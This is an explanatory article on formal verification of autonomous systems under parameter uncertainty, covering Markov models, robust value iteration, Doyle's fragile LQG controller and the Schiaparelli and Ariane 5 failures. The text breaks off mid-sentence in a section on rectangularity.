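# Formal verification of autonomous systems under parameter uncertainty

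## What it means to check a whole family of models

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software carrying out most of the proof, that a system meets a stated requirement. For an autonomous system such as a self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot, the requirement is typically that the system never gets into some dangerous situation, or does so only with a small probability. The proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of how the system moves and reacts. Models contain measured or estimated parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients, wind speeds and failure rates. Verification under parameter uncertainty means proving the requirement for all plausible values of those parameters, or for a stated share of them, rather than only for the best estimates.

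A car travelling at speed v on a level road, braking as hard as its tyres allow, stops within v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with friction 0.6, the stopping distance is 34 m, so the car stops 6 m short of an obstacle 40 m ahead. If the road is wet and the friction is really 0.4, the stopping distance is 51 m, and the car hits the obstacle at a little over 9 m/s (33 km/h). A proof that the car stops in time at friction 0.6 is still correct, but it doesn't cover the wet road.

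Friction here is a parameter, a quantity in the model whose value nobody knows exactly. The model with friction at its best estimate, 0.6, is the nominal model. If friction could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, that range is the region, and the models for all the values in it make up the family. With several parameters, the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each. The nominal model passes the check, but the family fails it because the car stops in time only if friction is at least 0.51. This boundary comes from solving a formula, but most systems have no such formula, and much of the subject consists of methods that work without one.

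### States, chances and choices

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with later inputs and disturbances, determine its future behavior. The car's state is its position and speed. The controller, now mostly software, turns measurements of the state into commands. The car's controller has only one command, "brake fully". Given a model and a controller, the reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, over all allowed initial states, disturbances and parameter values.

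Two seconds after braking starts, a car with friction 0.8 has travelled 24.3 m and slowed to 4.3 m/s. A car with friction 0.4 has travelled 32.2 m and is moving at 12.2 m/s. The states of the other cars in the family lie on the line segment between these two, and that segment is the reachable set at two seconds. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general principle that a system is safe if its reachable set never overlaps the unsafe states. In this example, the overlap begins about 2.7 seconds after braking starts, when the car with friction 0.4 reaches the obstacle.

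Exact reachable sets can rarely be computed, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains the true one. The box of all positions from 24.3 to 32.2 m and all speeds from 4.3 to 12.2 m/s is an over-approximation of the segment. It includes the state of a car that has covered 32.2 m and already slowed to 4.3 m/s, which no friction value in the family produces. The car is safe if the whole box is safe, but it may also be safe when part of the box is unsafe, because it may be unable to reach that part. For example, if the car had to stay above 5 m/s on a level crossing that starts 30 m ahead, the box would give a false alarm at two seconds, because it includes speeds below 5 m/s on the crossing that no car in the family could have at that time.

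The braking model has no randomness, so the friction determines the outcome. Where gusts, lost messages or component failures matter, engineers more often use a Markov chain, a model that moves between a set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of ever reaching a bad state from any other state is the average of that probability over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Applying this rule to every state gives a system of linear equations. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can solve these equations for very large chains.

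A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choice. In each state a decision-maker picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next move. A policy is the rule for picking actions, and fixing one turns the MDP into a Markov chain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines a Markov chain as an MDP with one available action per state. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, a conference talk (Parker, 2025), distinguishes two uses of MDPs. In verification, the choices stand for something outside anyone's control, such as the order in which several computers run, and one computes the worst case over all policies. In control, the robot makes the choices, and one computes the best ones.

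Most requirements on such models are reachability specifications, which concern whether the system ever enters a given set of states, either goals or dangers. A threshold specification limits the probability of this, such as crashing with probability at most 0.001 or arriving with probability at least 0.95. Parker's example is a robot on a small grid with two goal cells and a hazard. One specification is that the robot reaches the first goal with probability at least 0.5. Another is that it does so while avoiding the hazard. Such "reach-avoid" specifications are common in robotics because each half alone is too easy to satisfy. A parked robot avoids every hazard, and a robot that drives straight through the hazard may well reach the goal. Many specifications also include a deadline. In another of Parker's examples, an airbag must deploy within two time units of the trigger with probability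 at least 0.999. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, treat deadlines in models that combine choices, random delays and unknown rates.

### A chain that passes at its best estimate

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain small enough to check by hand. Only one path leads to the bad state, and its three moves have probabilities p, 1−p and q, in that order. At each point the alternative leads to safety. The probability of reaching the bad state is therefore p(1−p)q.

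In a hypothetical example, a drone flies down a narrow street where the probability of a gust in any given second is p. A gust knocks the drone off its line, and the autopilot leans into the wind to hold against the next one. If no second gust comes, which has probability 1−p, the lean carries the drone towards a wall, and with probability q it fails to correct in time. Both p and 1−p appear on this path because the first gust causes the lean and a second would have counteracted it.

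Say the best estimates are p = 0.4 and q = 0.7. Then the probability of a crash is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.168. If the specification allows at most 0.17, the nominal model passes, narrowly. (Limits on real systems are far stricter, often one in a million or less. The arithmetic does not care.) Heck and colleagues let p range from 0.3 to 0.6 and q from 0.6 to 0.7. Some members of that family:

| p | q | Probability of the bad state | Within 0.17? |
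|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (nominal) | 0.7 (nominal) | 0.168 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.126 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.147 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.144 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.168 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.175 | no |

The four rows after the nominal one are the corners of the region, its most extreme combinations, and all of them pass. The worst member of the family has p = 0.5, in the middle of the range for p, because p(1−p) is largest there. A tester who tried only the best estimate and the corners would have approved the system. This could not happen with the car, because less friction always means a longer stop, so the worst case is at the end of the range. The estimate does not have to be far off for the system to fail, since the probability at p = 0.42 and q = 0.7 is already 0.1705, just over the limit.

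Heck and colleagues check this family against limits of 20% and 15%. Every member meets the 20% limit. The worst member exceeds the 15% limit, but so does the nominal model, so checking the nominal model alone would reveal the failure. Checking the whole family is more useful for limits in between, such as 17%, where the nominal model may pass while other members fail.

### Chance inside the model and ignorance about the model

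Even someone who knew p and q exactly could not say whether the drone will crash on its next flight, because the outcome depends on chance, which belongs inside the model. Not knowing whether p is 0.4 or 0.5 is ignorance about which model is right. The literature calls chance aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. If the car is accelerated many times with the same force, it will reach a slightly different speed each time because of small effects that nobody can track. Its mass is fixed, but the engineers may know only that it is between 950 and 1050 kg. A better scale would remove the uncertainty about the mass but not the variation in speed.

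Parker's slides use two coins to show why ignorance should be modelled separately from chance. One coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. For a single toss of either coin, you should give heads a probability of one half. But the probability of getting ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1024 for the fair coin and one half for the other. Modelling ignorance as chance therefore gives the right probability for one toss but a badly wrong one for ten heads in a row. Safety usually depends on repeated events, because the same car brakes on the same misjudged tyres day after day.

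The same thing happens in the drone example. Someone who considers all values of p and q in the region equally likely can reasonably put the probability of a crash on the next flight at 0.156, the average over the region. That average is below the limit of 0.17, but it doesn't show that some models in the family exceed the limit.

Badings and colleagues also object that if only the range of the mass is known, there is no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the values within it. They do allow for the Bayesian approach, in which the analyst states beforehand how likely each value is. So the disagreement is about whether a trustworthy distribution exists. There may be decades of records for wind, but no data on the friction of a road that a car has never driven on. In that case, a uniform distribution is one more assumption and carries no information about the road.

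The two uncertainties can also be nested. In the drone example, the unknown quantities are themselves probabilities. This is usual in Markov models of autonomous systems, and it is why a single statement about such a system can contain two percentages with different meanings.

### Some members, every member, or what share

Given a family of models and a specification, the feasibility problem is to determine whether at least one member satisfies the specification, and the verification problem is to determine whether every member does. A third problem is to find what share of the members satisfy it, expressed as the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a model drawn at random from the family meets the specification.

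When the drone's limit is 0.17, the nominal member of the family passes but some others fail. About 92% of members pass if all points of the region are equally likely. Every member passes at a limit of 0.20, and none passes at 0.12 because the smallest probability in the family is 0.126. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, call a region accepting when all its members satisfy the specification, rejecting when all violate it, and inconclusive when it contains some of each. Dividing an inconclusive region into accepting and rejecting parts is often worthwhile because it shows the engineer which parameter values satisfy the specification. In one of their examples, a circuit with two kinds of logic gate, the division shows which combinations of gate failure rates make the circuit fail less than 30% of the time.

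A single parameter value, even one found by guessing, can prove that some model in the family passes or that not every model does. Proving that every model passes is harder because the family contains infinitely many models, and checking them one by one can never cover them all. It requires an argument about the whole parameter region at once.

The question to ask about a family of models depends on who sets the parameter. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) point out in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* that designers often leave probabilities open on purpose. For example, wireless devices wait for a random time before they retry a transmission, and the designer has to choose the probabilities. Early in a design, a component's failure rate may be unspecified because nobody has bought the component yet, and the analysis can help decide which manufacturer's part to buy. For parameters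 like these, the right question is whether some value meets the requirement, and the value found is then a design decision. Parker gives an example in which processes arranged in a ring toss coins to elect a leader, and the designer can ask whether a biased coin would let them elect one sooner.

Checking feasibility, meaning whether some parameter value satisfies the specification, is of little use when the environment sets the parameter. A car that can stop in time at one friction value may not at another, so the check needs to cover every value. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) agree that feasibility implicitly assumes controllable parameters, but they also criticize the requirement that the specification hold for every value. A drone may cope with nearly all weather but have no chance in a rare storm. If the parameter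 region includes that storm, the answer is "no", just as it would be for a drone that could hardly fly at all.

Their remedy is to ask what share of the family meets the requirement. The drone has to carry a payload from one end of a valley to the other in weather that differs from day to day, and historical weather data supply a distribution over the parameters. The requirement might then be that on at least 90% of days, the drone can complete its mission with at least a stated probability. The 90% counts days, which are the members of the family, while the mission probability describes chance within a single day. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for network protocols, where a distribution describes how packet loss and interference vary between installations and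 the Markov model describes what happens at random inside one of them. The paper acknowledges that the distribution in its experiments was assumed to be uniform, not measured in the field. Any result about a share depends on how accurate the distribution is. A guarantee for every member of the family needs no distribution, but the region must contain the true parameters.

Systems often have parameters of both sorts. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) calls them controllable and uncontrollable, and looks for a setting of the controllable parameters that works for all values of the uncontrollable ones. In its example, a beetle on a tiled floor must move in the same direction on every tile of a given colour. The designer picks a direction for each colour, the environment picks the starting tile,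 and the beetle has to reach its target from every possible start. In the drone example, suppose the designer could set p by routing flights through calmer or windier streets, while q stayed uncertain. Then p = 0.4 meets the limit of 0.17 for every q in the range, but p = 0.5 does not.

For MDPs, "every member satisfies the specification" can mean either that each member has some policy that works, or that a single policy works for all members. Suppose there are two routes across the valley, and the requirement is to succeed with probability at least 0.9. The northern route succeeds with probability 0.95 in a south wind and 0.6 in a north wind, and for the southern route these probabilities are reversed. If the operator sees the wind before take-off, both members of this family satisfy the requirement. If not, no policy satisfies it in both winds. Either route alone has a success probability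 of only 0.6 in its bad wind, and tossing a coin between them gives 0.775 in either wind. The valley study by Badings and colleagues uses the first reading because it assumes that the operator observes the weather on the day and adapts. A car that learns the friction only by braking does not know its parameters in advance, so it needs the second. A guarantee under the first reading does not apply to a system that cannot observe its parameters.

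### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

Finally, a family of models also depends on whether each parameter keeps one value for the whole run. A car's mass is nearly constant on a motorway, even if nobody knows it exactly. Friction can change during the run, because the road may be dry for thirty metres and then wet. A failure rate rises slowly with wear over months, so it can be treated as constant during one trip but not over the life of the vehicle.

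Huang and colleagues show the effect on a textbook model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its turning rate is unknown, up to a quarter turn per unit of time in either direction. If the rate is constant, the possible end positions after one unit of time form a thin curve, and a car that ends up left of its original line also points left. If the rate can vary along the way, the car can steer left and then right, and end up left of its line but pointing straight ahead. Letting the rate vary enlarges the family of possible motions, even though the parameter's range is the same.

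Sometimes the difference has no effect on the answer. For the braking car, the longest stop still comes from a constant friction of 0.4, even if friction can vary between 0.4 and 0.8 during the stop. The difference matters when raising a parameter increases the risk at one moment and reduces it at another, as with p for the drone. With p constant during the flight, the worst crash probability is 0.175. If p could be 0.6 in the first second and 0.3 in the next, it would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. A model that gives each transition its own independent range produces the same result.

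The operations researcher Garud Iyengar drew this distinction for Markov models in 2005. In his static model, an imagined adversary picks the unknown probabilities for a state and action once and must keep them. In the dynamic model, the adversary may pick again at every visit. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes his remark that the true probabilities are in fact fixed and the decision-maker merely cannot estimate them precisely, which makes the static model the natural description. But a dynamic adversary can do everything a static one can, so a guarantee against the dynamic adversary also holds against the static one, though it may be too cautious. Suilen and colleagues restate Iyengar's result that the two models give the same worst case if the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of all the others and the policy depends only on the current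 state. The result does not cover the drone example because the same p appears in two states.

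## Systems that failed because the model was wrong

In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed that a controller can be optimal for its nominal model and still be unstable on a model that differs from it by 1%. His example was a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator, the optimal controller for a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbances and measurement noise. "Optimal" here means that it minimizes the average of a cost that penalizes both deviations of the state and control effort. A Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, using the model to predict the effect of each command. A feedback law then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to get the next command.

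When sensors measure the whole state directly, no filter is needed, and engineers already knew that the regulator alone tolerates large errors. The system stays stable even if the actuator has half the assumed strength. Engineers did not know whether any such guarantee held with the filter in the loop. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none," showed that no such guarantee exists.

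### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Doyle's system has two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The primes denote rates of change, u is the command, w is a random disturbance and v is measurement noise. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The controller measures only x₁ and acts only on x₂. The designer chooses a weight q for penalizing deviations and a strength σ for the disturbance. The optimal feedback gain is then f = 2 + √(4+q) and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4+σ).

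Now let the actuator deliver m times the push that the controller commands, while the filter goes on assuming m = 1. The system is stable if every root of a certain fourth-degree polynomial has a negative real part, and this requires all the coefficients to be positive. Two of them depend on m, which gives Doyle's conditions:

d + f − 4 + 2(m−1)df > 0
1 + (1−m)df > 0

With q = σ = 60, both gains equal 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200(m−1) > 0, so m must exceed 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1−m) > 0, so m must stay below 1.01.

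Doyle offers these as necessary conditions, and they turn out not to be sufficient. The whole polynomial for gains of 10 is s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m−184)s + (101−100m). The standard stability test for polynomials, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, adds one more inequality, and that raises the lower limit from 0.92 to 0.930. At m = 0.925, for instance, both of Doyle's conditions hold and the system is unstable anyway. The same calculation for other gains gives:

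| Both gains | Range of m from Doyle's two conditions | Range of m that is actually stable |
|---|---|---|
| 4.24 (q = σ = 1) | 0.875 to 1.056 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 10 (q = σ = 60) | 0.92 to 1.01 | 0.930 to 1.01 |
| 100 (q = σ = 9600) | 0.9902 to 1.0001 | 0.9903 to 1.0001 |

With gains of 10 and an actuator 2% too strong, any small deviation eventually grows, doubling about every 16 units of time. Neither gain can fall below 4, so this system can never tolerate an actuator 7% too strong, whatever weights the designer picks. Doyle also noted that the margins shrink when the designer puts a small penalty on control effort or assumes strong disturbances. Control engineers had informally recommended both as ways to make a design less sensitive.

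Checking a family of models would have caught this instability. Actuator strength is an ordinary parameter that few designers would claim to know to within 1%. The range from 0.95 to 1.05 contains an unstable model at its upper end, so testing the two extremes is enough here, unlike in the drone example, where all the corners passed.

Controllers learned without an explicit model can also be fragile. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted Doyle's system to time steps of 0.1 seconds, with weights for which the optimal controller is stable only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. They then applied reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error against a score. The best controller from 30,000 random starts came within 8.3% of the optimal cost and was stable only for m between 0.9633 and 1.0109. They computed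 the scores exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so these were ideal conditions for reinforcement learning. As a learner improves at the nominal task, it gets closer to the fragile optimum. Their remedy was to perturb the system's input at random during training, in effect training on a family of models, which widens the margins but reduces performance somewhat.

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on how far any controller learned from N recorded runs must fall short of the optimum when N is large enough. In their variant of Doyle's example, a single parameter σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort, and the shortfall is proportional to 1/(Nσ^1.5). Making σ a hundred times smaller multiplies the number of runs needed by a thousand. The problem gets harder as the sensor gets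 better because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive.

### A wrong value and a missing effect

Doyle's model includes m but gives it the wrong value. A model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Widening a parameter's range repairs only the first kind of error.

Suppose the brakes of the car in the earlier example take half a second to act, but the braking model has no delay. At 20 m/s and friction 0.6, the car rolls 10 m before it starts to slow down, so it needs 44 m to stop instead of 34 m and hits the obstacle at 40 m. The family of models with friction from 0.4 to 0.8 happens to cover this case, because a car without the delay and with friction 0.46 also needs 44 m. It doesn't cover the delay at 5 m/s, where the real car needs 4.6 m and the longest stop in the family is 3.2 m. Matching the real car would take a friction of 0.28 at 5 m/s and 0.09 at 1 m/s. The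 matching friction approaches zero as the car's speed does, so no friction range with a lower bound above zero covers the delay at every speed. Adding the delay to the model as a separate parameter solves the problem, but only if the modeler thinks to include it.

More data doesn't necessarily correct a wrong model. Lee and colleagues consider a learner whose candidate models don't include the true one. As data accumulates, the estimate converges to the best-fitting candidate, and the remaining error may lie in the direction to which the controller is most sensitive. In their example, the learner fixes one actuator coefficient at a value that is wrong by ε, and the excess cost is proportional to ε² times the sensitivity, however many runs the learner records.

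### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to rehearse a later mission, crashed on 19 October 2016. An inquiry board under ESA's inspector general reported the next spring, and *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) is the public version of its findings.

ESA's engineers had a simulator of the whole descent, built from sub-models of the atmosphere, the capsule, the parachute, the sensors and so on. Instead of relying on a nominal model, they ran the simulator many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain parameters (Monte Carlo simulation) and set the design margins from the results. The board called this the state of the art and noted that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) does the same. It added that "one mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything".

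The mistake was in the parachute model. The parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07, and inflated in about one second, as predicted. Engineers expected only moderate swinging after that, based on simulations, but the capsule swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its scale and raised a warning flag. The model assumed that the capsule's attitude determines the canopy's position when inflation starts. It also left out area oscillations, in which a supersonic canopy rapidly closes partway and reopens, making the pull on the line pulse. The board concluded that area oscillations alone could explain the unexpected rotation.

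The crash followed in a few steps:

1. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth. Adding up this constant rate left the estimated attitude wrong by about 165 degrees, so by the software's reckoning the capsule hung almost upside down.
2. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To get the altitude, the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a true height of 3.7 km would come out as roughly −3.6 km.
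3. A check comparing the radar with the other sensors failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would be the radar's fault, and also that landing without the radar was impossible, so the software accepted the radar data and never questioned the attitude.
4. At a negative altitude, the conditions for dropping the parachute held immediately. The braking engines fired for three seconds and shut down, because the estimated energy was already below the landing threshold. The capsule fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at around 150 m/s.

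ESA's sampling checked a family of models but missed this failure, because no value of wind, mass or Mach number makes a canopy pulse if the equations contain no pulsing. When JPL repeated the sampling after the crash with its own, more detailed parachute model, a substantial number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit. The sampling method was adequate, but ESA's family of models did not include the relevant ones. NASA's wind-tunnel tests and earlier flights had already shown this kind of motion, so the board considered that the engineers should have expected it.

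The failure did partly concern parameters. The model included the angle between the parachute line and the capsule's axis, but nobody had run a worst-case analysis of it. The board thought it rather likely that this angle exceeded 8 or 9 degrees at inflation, which was enough to overload the sensor. One pre-flight run had already reached more than 150 degrees per second, and the board judged the margin above that figure inadequate. A deliberate search for the worst angle might therefore have exposed the danger even without the pulsing. The team also believed that the flag stayed up for 15 milliseconds, when it stayed up for much longer. But varying that time in the simulator would presumably have shown little, because the simulated parachute did nothing that would make the sensor raise the flag.

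The board wrote that a sufficiently conservative treatment of uncertainty was missing, and that Monte Carlo results become meaningless when one sub-model is unrepresentative. It recommended deliberately varying each influential parameter, starting from the worst expected conditions, and looking for contributors missing from the list. For the follow-up mission, it also proposed defining stress cases with an oscillating force on the parachute line that changes in size and direction, as a crude substitute for the missing physics. This is an over-approximation in the sense of the previous section. The engineers need only a force at least as bad as the real one, not a correct theory of canopies, but choosing its size requires measuring the gap between the model and the real system.

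### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the ignition sequence began. It carried two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured its orientation and motion. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both shut down for the same reason, within a twentieth of a second of each other.

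The software in Ariane 5's inertial reference units came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a feature that had let Ariane 4 resume an interrupted countdown quickly but had no use on Ariane 5. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number overflowed.

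The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and the backup will be healthy. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Ariane 5 failed because a parameter went outside its assumed range, which had been taken from Ariane 4. A check at Ariane 5's nominal trajectory would have found the error if it had included the real software. After the accident, engineers ran that software with the flight's actual trajectory, and it failed in the same way. Verifying a family of models built around Ariane 4's trajectories would have missed the error.

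The project did simulate a family of Ariane 5 flights, varying properties of the launcher and the atmosphere. In those simulations, a simplified program replaced the measuring units and did not reproduce their internal workings, so the faulty conversion never ran. The software analysis covered that conversion, but the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze the unprotected variables. It reported that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and checking the range of every internal variable.

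### What accident reports cannot count

Inquiry boards investigate failures, so their reports don't show how often wrong models cause accidents. A model can be badly wrong and do no harm. Tolker-Nielsen notes that if Schiaparelli's warning flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have landed, and nobody would have discovered that the parachute model was wrong. Ariane 4 flew with the unprotected conversion without trouble. The reports also don't count the problems that checking caught, although the Ariane board mentions that reviews in a program of that size catch thousands. Doyle constructed his example to settle a mathematical question. It proves that an LQG regulator can have almost no margin, but it doesn't show how often regulators in use have so little.

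The missing check also looks easier in hindsight than it was. After the Ariane accident, some software engineers argued that writing the routine's assumptions into its code would have exposed the fault, because any competent quality team would have checked them against the new rocket. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* replies that this would have required a series of events, starting with someone writing the critical assumption correctly in the original code, and that circumstances in the Ariane project could have prevented any of them. Similarly, a family check would have found the overflow only if someone had listed horizontal velocity as a parameter and given it Ariane 5's range.

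## Markov models whose probabilities lie in ranges

Engineers can rarely give the exact probability of a gust, but they can often give a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6. An interval Markov chain has the states and transitions of an ordinary Markov chain, but each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. It represents every ordinary chain whose probabilities fall within these limits and add up to 1 over the transitions leaving each state. The limits may come from counts of observed events or from dividing a continuous motion into a finite number of states.

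In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) labelled each transition with a set of allowed probabilities to specify what a component may do. Any process that stays within these sets is an acceptable implementation. *Consistency and Refinement for Interval Markov Chains* describes the standard reading, in which an interval chain stands for the set of all Markov chains that satisfy its constraints. In verification, the intervals instead describe what engineers don't know about a system, but the set of chains is the same.

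An interval MDP adds actions, each with its own probability ranges. Robust MDPs are more general because the allowed probabilities can form any set. The set may contain every distribution within a stated distance of a best estimate, or a short list of complete MDPs. In the valley example from the first section, the list has two MDPs, one for the north wind and one for the south wind.

Most methods treat verification as a game in which a decision-maker picks the actions and an imagined opponent, called "nature", picks probabilities from the allowed set to try to make the requirement fail. If the requirement holds against this opponent, it holds for every model in the family.

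### Finding the worst probabilities

Let V(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a danger from state s when the opponent plays as well as possible. Robust value iteration computes V in rounds. It starts with V = 1 in the dangerous states and V = 0 everywhere else. In each round, the dangerous states stay at 1 and every other state gets a new value:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over a ( max over P ( Σ P(s′) · Vₙ(s′) ) )

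The sum over the possible next states s′ is the weighted average that gives the probability of reaching a bad state in an ordinary Markov chain. The inner maximum is the opponent's choice among the distributions P allowed for state s and action a, and the outer minimum is the robot's choice of action. A Markov chain has only one action per state, so the outer minimum disappears. If the actions stand for things outside the robot's control, the outer minimum becomes a maximum. When the robot is trying to reach a goal rather than avoid a danger, it maximizes and the opponent minimizes. Suilen and colleagues present the same scheme for expected rewards, where each move's reward is added to the sum.

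The only new work compared with an ordinary MDP is the inner maximum. It ranges over infinitely many distributions, but with interval limits it needs only a sort. Suppose a drone can be in one of three states a second from now:

| Next state | Crash probability from there | Lower limit | Upper limit | Opponent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the wall | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Off its line | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
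| On its line | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The opponent first gives each state its lower limit. These limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. The opponent adds 0.2 to the most dangerous state, near the wall, which brings it to its upper limit. The last 0.1 goes to the state off the line, and the state on the line stays at its lower limit. The crash probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.42. No allowed distribution gives more, because any change would move probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one. With nominal probabilities of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65, the crash probability would be 0.30.

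When the model contains loops, the result depends on how many rounds are computed. Suppose a hovering drone hits a wall in any given second with probability 0.01 to 0.03, lands with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and otherwise keeps hovering. The opponent picks 0.03 for hitting the wall and 0.1 for landing, which leaves 0.87 for hovering. The computed crash probability is 0.03 after one round and 0.17 after ten, and it settles at 0.03/0.13 = 0.23. The nominal model, with 0.02 and 0.2, gives 0.09. Because the computed values rise towards the answer, stopping too early gives a crash probability that is too low. Careful implementations therefore also compute an upper bound that falls towards the answer.

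Value iteration can need a very large number of rounds in bad cases, even for ordinary MDPs, so it doesn't settle how hard the problem is in principle. An older approach turned the interval model into an ordinary MDP with one action for each extreme distribution the opponent might pick. The number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially. A state with 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, has about 3.9 million of them. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li and colleagues, 2013) avoids listing them by replacing the opponent's maximization with its dual, a problem in which every candidate solution gives an upper bound on the maximum. The whole check then becomes a single convex optimization problem whose size grows polynomially with the model.

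Their program took 1,341 seconds on an uncertain model with 1.26 million states and transitions, while PRISM took 2,047 seconds on the same model without uncertainty. On a model with 14.2 million states and transitions, their program did not finish within its one-hour limit, while PRISM finished in 31 minutes. The result also covers sets other than intervals if they are convex, meaning any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. One such set contains all distributions that make the observed counts sufficiently likely. It is less pessimistic than intervals because it excludes combinations in which several probabilities are at their limits at once.

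### How much small ranges can change the answer

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Storm model checker to a children's board game. The players throw a six-sided die. Four faces each let them pick a particular kind of fruit, the fifth lets them pick any fruit, and the sixth moves a raven one step closer to the orchard. The players win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives. With a fair die and the best choices, they win with probability 0.6314.

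The tutorial then widens the probability of each face from 1/6 to a range from 5/36 to 7/36. If the opponent picks the probabilities within these ranges that are worst for the players, they win with probability 0.4315. If the probabilities are the best for the players, they win with probability 0.7961. The inner step is the same except that it sorts the next states in the opposite order. Changing each face's probability by at most 1/36 affects the players' chance of winning much more than how they choose their fruit.

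Only 0.4315 is a guarantee, because the players have a policy that wins with at least that probability for every die within the ranges. The 0.7961 is the highest winning probability that any die in the family allows, so any higher target is out of reach. One setting in the tutorial's code switches between the two interpretations, so a user who picks the wrong one gets the correct value for the other interpretation.

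The value 0.4315 is probably too pessimistic even for a real loaded die, whose bias is fixed. The ranges in different states of the game are independent, so the opponent can choose a new bias for every position, for example towards whichever fruit has just run out. A fixed bias can do no more harm than that.

Puggelli and colleagues found that parameter uncertainty had large effects in network protocols. In one protocol, several processes toss coins to agree on a value, and a design parameter R controls how long they keep tossing before they decide. With fair coins, raising R raises the guaranteed probability that they all settle on a particular value, towards a ceiling of 0.5. The researchers then let one of four processes toss a coin whose probability of heads could deviate by 1%, to between 0.495 and 0.505. The guarantee soon fell as R increased. With a deviation of 15%, it quickly dropped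 to zero. They suggest that a longer protocol may give the faulty process more opportunities to prevent agreement. A designer who tuned R on the fair-coin model would therefore make the real system worse.

The other case is a device that joins a home network and must get a unique address before a deadline. Uncertainty about how often messages get lost raised the worst-case probability of failure by up to about ten times. When the probability of choosing a free address was uncertain too, the increase reached about fifteen times.

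### Independence between states and actions

The sorting step works because the opponent can choose the worst distribution for one state and action without affecting its choices for any other. This property is called rectangularity. Iyengar (2005) proved that when it holds, the main results of dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, carry over to uncertain probabilities.

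Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with a small model. In state 0, action a leads to state 1 with probability x and otherwise stays put, while action b leads to state 1 with probability y and otherwise to state 2. From state 2, the system returns to state 0 with probability z. They define three sets of allowed values:

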